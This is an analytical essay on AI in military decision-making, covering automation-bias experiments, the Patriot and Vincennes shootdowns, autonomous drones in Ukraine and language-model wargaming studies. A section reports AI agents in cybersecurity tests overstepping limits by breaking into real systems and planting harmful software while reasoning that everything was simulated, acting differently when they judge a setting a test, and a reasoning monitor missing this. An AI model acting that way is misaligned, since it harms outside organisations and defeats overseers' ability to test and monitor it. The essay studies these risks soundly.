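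The check needed at Minab was much smaller than a complete update. If an analyst spent five minutes on each of 1,000 targets, comparing a recent image with a public map, the work would take about 83 hours. Ten people, as many as Central Command's civilian harm team had before the cuts, could finish it in little more than one working day. The administration spent weeks planning the war, as two dozen senators pointed out in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to Hegseth and Cooper. Five minutes would probably have been enough to find this school, though not to find a family hiding in a cellar.

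## Do officers question what the machine recommends?

Officials involved in the Minab inquiry said some staff relied too much on Maven. Many critics expect the same of anyone who approves a machine's recommendations, and they call human approval a rubber stamp. Opinio Juris recounts that intelligence officers used that phrase for the 20-second checks in Gaza, although Kahn and colleagues think reports of such brief checks were probably wrong. Shereshevsky objects that legal scholars often assert such deference without evidence, and that the claim may become conventional wisdom before anyone has tested it.

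Three recent experiments tested whether soldiers and cadets defer to a machine's recommendations, and none found widespread deference. But the participants worked in conditions that made it fairly easy to question the machine, and those conditions are often missing in combat.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice despite evidence against it. For example, an officer might approve a strike on an object the software labels a launcher, even though the video shows a crane. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an analyst may skip checking the date of a satellite picture because the software usually flags old pictures and hasn't flagged this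 one.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, give several reasons why people might defer to the software. Computers seem objective, and accepting a ready-made answer saves effort. Deferring may also ease an officer's conscience, because an officer who followed the software can put some of the blame on it if children die.

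Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to follow it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people often preferred a human forecaster to a statistical algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. When both made the same mistake, people lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human.

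Whether too much or too little trust in software is more dangerous for civilians depends on what the software does. An officer who distrusts software that proposes targets may spare a farmer misidentified as a fighter, but the same distrust could lead the officer to ignore a warning about children in a courtyard and kill them.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied when people reject an AI's advice and when they follow it too readily. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little followed it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in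 which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a one-day introduction to AI could make them trust it more than they should. The survey is weaker evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered its questions about AI correctly.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

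Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the participant then learned what an AI or a human analyst had concluded, and could keep or change the first answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. After giving their own answer, the cadets switched to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. But these percentages include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

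Cadets in the study also rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and the public did so in 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

This seems to overstate the aversion. The study counts any failure to switch to a correct answer as rejection, but a cadet who had already given the answer the AI recommended had no reason to switch. The analysis seems to include such cases. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, which is nearly all of them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

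A rough correction for trials where the cadets already agreed with the AI changes the result. The AI would have been right in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the cadets did not switch answers in 229 of those. If their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in the practice rounds, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 trials. That leaves 59 trials where the AI could have corrected a mistake, and the cadets rejected the correction in about 30 of them, or half. On this estimate, they also gave up a right answer for a wrong one about a tenth of the time. Their first answers were probably less accurate in the experiment than in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, and lower accuracy would mean more real rejections.

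Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education helped the cadets, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public was, but also more worried about its dangers. Sensibly, they changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, whether human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way.

The evidence that knowledge of AI protected the cadets is weaker. Participants who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its bad advice, once the analysis accounted for whether they were cadets. The cadets and the public may also have differed in how hard they tried. In practice rounds with two possible answers, the public was right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but that may not fully correct for people who weren't paying attention.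 The cadets were also not a random sample, since fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to a real decision to attack. Shereshevsky ran it with the political scientist Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech. They built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

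Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

Participants were less wary of the AI when they were given more information about the basis for a recommendation. According to the abstract, this reduced their aversion, while Shereshevsky says that more detail eliminated the gap between the AI and the human officers. Neither summary gives the size of that gap, which matters because participants could be averse to the AI and still approve most of the strikes it recommended. They might, for example, have approved 90 percent of strikes based on human intelligence and 85 percent of those based on the AI.

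The comparison also doesn't show whether participants could tell a good recommendation from a bad one. An officer can approve a human analyst's work without questioning it too, and the analyst may be wrong more often than the software.

For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the explanations improved decisions. An explanation might show that a man is on the list only because he once shared a phone with a fighter, or it might make a weak recommendation look well founded. According to the abstract, the explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluations. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. A useful follow-up would test whether officers reject more incorrect recommendations when these come with explanations.

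Participants differed partly for reasons unrelated to the software. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the study's tables, said that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Another wondered whether soldiers act differently when they know researchers are watching, since the study's results seem hard to reconcile with the 20-second approvals reported in Gaza.

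### Whether to shoot

Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers on a faster decision at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, filmed with volunteer actors. In each clip, a stranger appeared near the team. The cadet aimed with a mouse and could click to shoot, but the orders allowed shooting only after positively identifying hostile intent.

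In one set of clips, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman carried a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those an object-recognition system would add, some of them wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels detectably changed whether the cadets chose correctly, though they may still have had an effect. In the higher-resolution version of the rifle-and-camera clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error was wide enough that a correct label could have raised the odds of a right decision by about half or lowered them by about a third.

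The object the stranger carried in those clips mattered much more. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, which converts them into probabilities, the cadets chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent when he had a camera, meaning they usually shot the person with the camera.

This weakens the case that AI warnings will protect civilians. The cadets made the kind of mistake that a correct label should prevent, but the labels didn't detectably help. This may be partly because the researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool, even when they think the tool is probably accurate.

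### What the experiments leave out

In both cadet experiments, participants could look at the aircraft or the stranger and judge for themselves. An officer reviewing a Lavender score can't tell from a photograph whether someone belongs to an armed group, and the score comes from phone records and other data that would take hours to check. Kahn and colleagues included harder rounds, probably more like a real targeting decision, in which one of the aircraft's identifying features was completely hidden. They left these rounds out of their test for automation bias because participants couldn't verify the advice.

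The West Point cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. People notice that they disagree with a machine more easily when they have already formed their own opinion, so the experiment may make cadets look more independent than they would be at work.

The experimental AI was also far less accurate than any system an army would want to use. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an officer reviews 200 targets in a night, and the software gets 190 of them right. If the first 60 are correct, the officer may reasonably start checking less carefully, but all ten mistakes are somewhere in the remaining 140. The West Point survey took about 12 minutes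 and the Australian cadets watched 12 clips, so neither experiment tested how people behave late in a long shift.

Participants in the experiments had no commander demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standing procedures could direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, an officer could distrust the software and still approve its recommendations, out of obedience or because there is no time to investigate. The Israeli experiment may differ from the accounts from Gaza because it measured what people prefer when they are free to choose, while the officers described what their unit expected of them.

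An army's approval of a system may also affect how much its soldiers trust it. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that US service members' trust in AI-enhanced weapons and equipment depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. A warning that labels may be wrong, like the one the Australian cadets received, could make soldiers cautious, but a commander's assurance that the system has passed every test could make them less cautious.

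None of the three experiments tested errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine doesn't flag it. At West Point, participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the researchers could not see whether the lack of advice misled them. Cadets who are good at spotting a wrong label may be no better than others at noticing a missing one. The reported over-reliance on Maven in Minab was of this kind, since staff expected a warning about old intelligence and, when none appeared, assumed the intelligence was current.

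### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate incident, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Operators usually deferred to the automated settings, which made it easier for the machine's errors to become fatal.

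In the Tornado case, the Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, so the crew believed their battery was under attack. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited and the threat had been real, they could have been killed.

A cadet who doubts a label on a screen takes no such risk. The Patriot crew's deference also came partly from training, so it may say little about whether people naturally trust machines too much, but it does show that an army can train its soldiers to trust them too much. The accidents can't show how often crews fail to question the system, because there is no comparable record of the times a crew correctly held fire.

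### What happened aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Crootof cites the shootdown as a case where the crew deferred to a mistake by Aegis, the ship's combat system, while Kahn and colleagues cite it as one where the crew rejected a correct identification.

The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, contradicts Crootof's version and only partly supports the other one. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the inquiry found the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew thought it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter jet. The captain ordered two missiles fired, and they hit the airliner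 nine miles away.

Even the Pentagon's first public account repeated the mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described the aircraft as diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet. Fogarty found that it was at 10,000 feet and climbing.

The case is a poor example of either automation bias or algorithm aversion, because the Aegis data were right and the inquiry describes the crew as misreading them. Kahn and colleagues go too far in saying that the crew rejected the system's output, since that suggests the crew understood what Aegis showed and decided against it. One crew member also reported a military transponder code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, although the airliner was transmitting a civilian code. The inquiry faulted an officer for not adequately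 verifying the information he gave the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The captain was acting on what he was told by a crew under severe stress.

The inquiry warrants some caution because the Navy was investigating its own ship and its own expensive system. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis. A memorandum in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, approved the findings and withdrew an administrative censure. But the error is hard to explain as deference to the machine unless the inquiry was also wrong about the data Aegis supplied.

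The Pentagon's response suggests that the way Aegis presented its data was part of the problem. Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Carlucci announced changes to the displays of critical information about approaching targets, and psychological testing for their operators. Accurate altitude readings are little help if a frightened operator can't quickly tell whether the numbers are rising or falling. An upward arrow beside the airliner's symbol might have led someone to question the order to fire.

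## How can a military system stray from what its commanders intend?

A clearer display helps only if a person makes the decision. Some drones in Ukraine now fly without a radio link and pick their own targets, so nobody can spot a mistake on a screen. Critics of such weapons warn of a "loss of control", which can mean three different problems. A system can make an error, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank. It can behave in ways nobody could predict, even though every part works as designed. Or it can pursue its task against the wishes of its operators.

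Errors in military systems are common and well documented, as the Patriot shootdowns show, but there is less evidence of unpredictable behaviour in combat. In the CSIS study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) describes a case from May 2025 in which seven Russian V2U attack drones left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Outside observers don't know what the Russians had programmed the drones to do. If the software was meant to search for crowded places and wait for the rest of the group, the attack would not have surprised the drones' developers.

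No public evidence shows a military system pursuing its task against its operators' wishes. The closest evidence comes from civilian cybersecurity tests in 2026.

### Unfamiliar scenes and poor descriptions

Snow can confuse an image recogniser that has seen too little winter footage, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A Ukrainian officer told the outlet that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, even though the models had trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. Distant vehicles are even harder to recognise because they may cover only a few pixels.

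Developers usually have the drone attack only when the match is strong enough. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, said its model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty. In his demonstration, a percentage appeared above each vehicle and was lower for those further away. Such a score seems to be the model's confidence, which is not the same as its accuracy. To find out how often labels with a score of 80 percent are correct, someone has to check many of them against what the vehicles actually were, and the result may change with conditions such as snow.

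A system that recognizes objects perfectly can still select the wrong target if the target is poorly described. Developers who want a drone to stop the enemy's supply trucks have to describe them by what the drone can see, such as "a truck on this road", but that description also fits a bread truck.

According to Bondar, the V2U's software picks out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion. Human activity beside a road could be an infantry squad or a queue for a bus. The cheaper and far more common Molniya drone has even simpler software. After an operator locks on to a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it.

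Drones that run the same model share its weaknesses. A tired pilot might mistake a van for a military truck once, but software that confuses the two may do so on every drone that carries it.

### Deception and retraining

An enemy can deliberately create scenes unlike any in the software's training data. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, of a system meant to spot people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to train it to recognize people. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the sensor without being detected.

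All eight people evaded detection by the system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of himself. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and none of them looked like a person walking.

A DARPA official describes the test in Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Scharre cautioned that the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023, and a current system with more varied training would probably catch the man behind the tree. He argues more broadly that soldiers will keep inventing new tricks. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian air bases, the Russians put tyres and different coats of paint on their aircraft, which could make them harder for software to match with stored pictures.

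The Marines' tricks made the system miss people, which endangers the squad it protects. Tricks that make something harmless look like a target are worse for civilians. For example, if a drone searches for vehicles with a certain kind of antenna, the enemy could mount old antennas on abandoned cars to waste the drones, and families might be sheltering next to those cars. Decoys also fool people, and CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that software can detect some decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, provided its developers keep updating it.

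Updates also create risk, because the system in the field may no longer be the one that passed the tests. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an essay by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security News Wire, distinguishes static systems, which learn once from fixed data, from those that keep learning after deployment. Testers can measure a static system's weaknesses before anyone uses it, but the certification of a system that keeps learning covers only an earlier version.

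If an army starts moving ammunition in white vans, a target-recognition system that learns from recent strikes may come to treat white vans as targets, and it will still do so after the army has stopped using them and only civilians drive them.

Areej acknowledges that none of the known cases in Ukraine involved a weapon adapting to battlefield data by itself. The closest example in Bondar's study is Mushtra-E, a Russian system for retraining drones' recognition models at airbases or in the field. It takes footage only from the user's own drones, checks it, retrains the model on it and loads the model back onto the drones. That restriction keeps out files planted by an enemy, but the enemy can still stage what the drones film. A sensible safeguard would be to rerun the original tests, including the pictures of civilian vehicles, on each updated model before the drones fly with it.

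### Jamming and the lost link

A person can interrupt an attack only if a signal can still reach the weapon. Jamming blocks that signal, and some designers have responded by removing the radio link. V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 carried modems for mobile networks, while those from October and November had no communication equipment. The later drones have no control signal to jam, but nobody can call them back if a school bus stops beside the target.

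Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but it lands soon after firing, and the crew has chosen where to aim it. The V2U has an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres and searches for its own target when it arrives, so more can change between the last human decision and the explosion.

Both sides accept this because jamming defeats so many ordinary drones. CSIS reported in 2025, based on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Training takes 30 minutes to a day, which matters to an army short of soldiers. Drones guided by fibre-optic cable also resist jamming, but the cable adds weight and limits their range.

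These gains come mostly from software that flies to a target a person has chosen. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold in less than a year, and that a human still decides whether to strike. The ministry tested drones from seven companies, which had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies passed by hitting it in at least two of three attempts. That is a lenient test, since a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. It also didn't measure whether the drones could tell an armoured vehicle from a civilian one.

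In an interview quoted by Gwara Media (2026), the Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov predicted that long-range drones on both sides will eventually use cameras to choose their own targets, because jamming will block satellite navigation everywhere. An operator could then send a drone in a given direction to look for the first warehouse. Beskrestnov said Russia had already used AI-equipped V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

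Experts disagree about how far armies have got with fully autonomous weapons. Bondar thinks Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Developers and analysts told Euromaidan Press that nobody could yet make such weapons reliable on a large scale, though one said both sides already had the capability and seldom used it. These views could all be right if armies are trying out weapons they don't yet trust.

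### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. A unit sent ten quadcopters to the front with "Terminator mode" switched on and no video or control link, according to *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Pilots later flew other drones over the area and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck" among the victims.

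HuffPost Greece's summary adds that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before they began searching, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. It also lists the main gaps in the evidence: no footage shows the drones hitting anyone, so the unit inferred the deaths afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology, did not oversee the test.

His account is believable, since the parts existed in 2024 and he had little reason to admit to something that Ukraine's rules forbid. But he sells drones, and something else could have killed the soldiers on a front line under constant shelling. It is also unclear from his account how well the drones worked. Ten of them reportedly hit a truck and a couple of soldiers, and he said the technology never went into wider use.

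Ukraine bans its drones from choosing human targets by themselves in the last stage of an attack, though officials have discussed loosening the rule with manufacturers.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage.

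The Ukrainian experts found a camera but no antenna through which an operator could have steered the drone. It had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The missing antenna doesn't prove that the drone chose its target, because it could have followed a preprogrammed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. A small Nvidia computer, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars, is stronger evidence. Its data were unencrypted, and the experts say they found pictures of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects, including propane tanks, the software was trained to recognise and attack.

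Outsiders have not been able to check all of this. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones that failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the published photographs don't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not confirmed the account. Bondar told the newspaper that, if the findings are correct, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

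The Russian operators had still made most of the decisions. They sent the drone to that petrol station, and someone had trained the software to look for propane tanks. They left the software to choose the exact object to hit. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed even at that, because it couldn't get round a building near the station and exploded there.

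The attack is therefore good evidence that a weapon with autonomous targeting has killed civilians, but weak evidence that its commanders lost control of it. The software made an error in the last seconds of the flight. If the software had worked perfectly, the weapon would have blown up propane tanks at a city petrol station, which could have killed more people.

### AI models that entered real systems during tests

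The software in these drones recognises objects but can't plan or look for a way round an obstacle to its task, so we can learn little from it about whether a system might pursue a task against its operators' wishes. Language models that work as agents can do both, and in 2026 several of them broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. None of these incidents was military or involved weapons.

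Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents with its Claude models. In each, a model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It wasn't told which systems were off limits.

The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that one target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model checked whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the record.

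Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which put harmful software in a public repository, and real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it wasn't. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

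Anthropic calls this recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The incidents therefore only partly support the fear that machines will disobey. The models did things their operators would have forbidden, but they did them to finish their assigned task, and nobody had told them where to stop. Anthropic is judging its own product, although it has released the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

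A configuration mistake can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, which testers had deliberately let it access. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

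Armed forces constantly rehearse on the software they would use in war, so it matters what the models had been told about the simulation. A cyber unit might train an agent on a copy of an enemy's power grid, and someone might then connect the same agent to the real grid to gather information. If the agent treats the real grid as another exercise, it may shut down a city's electricity. An enemy might also plant signs of an exercise on its own network to confuse the agent.

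Testing is also harder when a model believes it is in a simulation. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real one. An army that tested an agent only in exercises would be similarly unsure how the agent would behave in a war.

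Supervisors can't rely on the model's own explanation either. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. The simplest protection is physical separation. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Similarly, a military agent in training should have no connection to live weapons or outside networks, regardless of its instructions.

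### The pressure to delegate

Commanders may know all these risks and still hand more decisions to machines because they expect the enemy to do the same. British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Ukraine's former top commander, Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, has said that his country must win the race for autonomous weapons by 2027. Ukrainian forces are already testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to the country's former defence minister, though nobody has reported deaths from the tests.

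An enemy's willingness to let machines choose targets is a reason to do the same only if keeping humans in control is losing battles. The improvement CSIS reported came from autonomous navigation, which an army can use while people still choose the targets. A person can choose a bridge or fuel depot from images before launch, and jamming won't undo that choice. The case for delegating the choice is stronger for targets that move. If a missile launcher deep inside a jammed area moves every hour, a drone that can't search on its own will probably arrive after the launcher has left.

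The journalist Craig Smith notes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that Ukraine also has a strong reason for restraint. It is fighting mostly on its own land, so its drones' mistakes would mostly kill Ukrainians.

### Limits on area, time and target

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that commanders can keep control by limiting where a weapon searches, for how long, and what it may attack. According to Smith, the human approves a box on the map and anything inside it that the software recognises as a target, rather than each target individually.

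A simple calculation shows how much the first two limits can help. Suppose a recogniser mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a military one, independently each time. The table shows the chance that a drone watching a road makes at least one such mistake, if no real target turns up first.

| Road | Civilian vehicles per hour | Search time | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 600 | 2 hours | more than 99% |
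| City street | 600 | 10 minutes | 39% |
| Abandoned road near the front | 1 | 2 hours | 1% |
| Abandoned road near the front | 1 | 10 minutes | less than 0.1% |

The software is the same in all four cases. It might be safer than a frightened gunner on the abandoned road, but no commander could justify using it on the city street.

The table applies only if the drone stays inside its box. A drone without satellite navigation has to work out its position from the ground below, and if snow or smoke makes that estimate wrong, the box shifts by the same distance. Designers could have the drone disarm itself when its position estimate is too uncertain, though commanders would lose some attacks. The area may also be less empty than it looks, because some people stay in front-line villages and others come back for their animals.

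Restricting a weapon to certain types of target helps most when those targets are distinctive and have nobody on board. Ukraine has developed interceptors that can hunt Russia's Shahed attack drones largely by themselves once an operator has picked one out. If an interceptor mistakes a bird for a Shahed, it is wasted. People are the hardest target to define, since camera images may not show whether someone is a soldier or a medic, or whether a wounded man has stopped fighting. A weapon that mistakes a farmer for a soldier kills him. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict, with strict limits on the rest, according to Outlook India (2026). Governments are still negotiating over such rules.

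These limits restrain the software but not the commander who sets them. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had a narrow assignment by these standards, with one petrol station to attack and a trained list of objects to look for. The three people died because its operators had included a civilian petrol station in the area it was allowed to attack.

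## Do language models give restrained advice on the use of force?

Armies are already trying language models for drafting tactical plans, so a commander who sets such limits may also ask a model what to attack, or whether to attack at all. Researchers have tested the models' advice by having them play leaders and advisers in fictional crises. In one study, nuclear weapons were used in nearly every game, while in another the models recommended nuclear strikes in fewer than 2 percent of answers. Differences in test design probably explain much of that gap.

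### The first crisis simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The same model ran every country in a game, and no people played. The team tested five models, running ten games per model from each of three starting points: a calm world, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack.

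All the models escalated at first and built up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the calm world, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, or slightly more than one strike per game. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear strikes for about 7 percent of its actions, in one case with the stated reason "We have it! Let's use it."

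In the best comparison with people, also from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues put 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, through a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three GPT models simulate teams in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on ten, and GPT-4o on nine. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon do the targeting.

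### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn of the 21 games, each side announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

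Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes short of all-out war, in 95 percent of the games. That figure may be somewhat too high because he counts any move at or above the level of a limited strike, and two of the higher moves are threats against cities rather than attacks. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear move that the game's rule for random accidents raised to the maximum.

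No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing. This is less surprising given that the rules awarded territory to whichever side took the more extreme action. A side that conceded would normally lose territory, and a large enough loss ended the game. Some briefings also encouraged escalation. According to one, whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate". No people played under these rules, so we don't know whether experts would have shown more restraint.

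In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 written crises instead of running a wargame. They asked what a nuclear-armed state should do in each, with five options from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

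The two studies' results differ partly because one counts games and the other counts answers. Payne's games contained about 31 choices each. If a model chose to use nuclear weapons 2 percent of the time, independently of its earlier choices, a little under half of such games would include at least one nuclear strike. The remaining difference between that figure and 95 percent probably comes from the rules, the briefings and the choice of models.

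The advice was also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing the order of the options, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An officer who asks only once wouldn't notice this. Consistent advice isn't necessarily cautious, though, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

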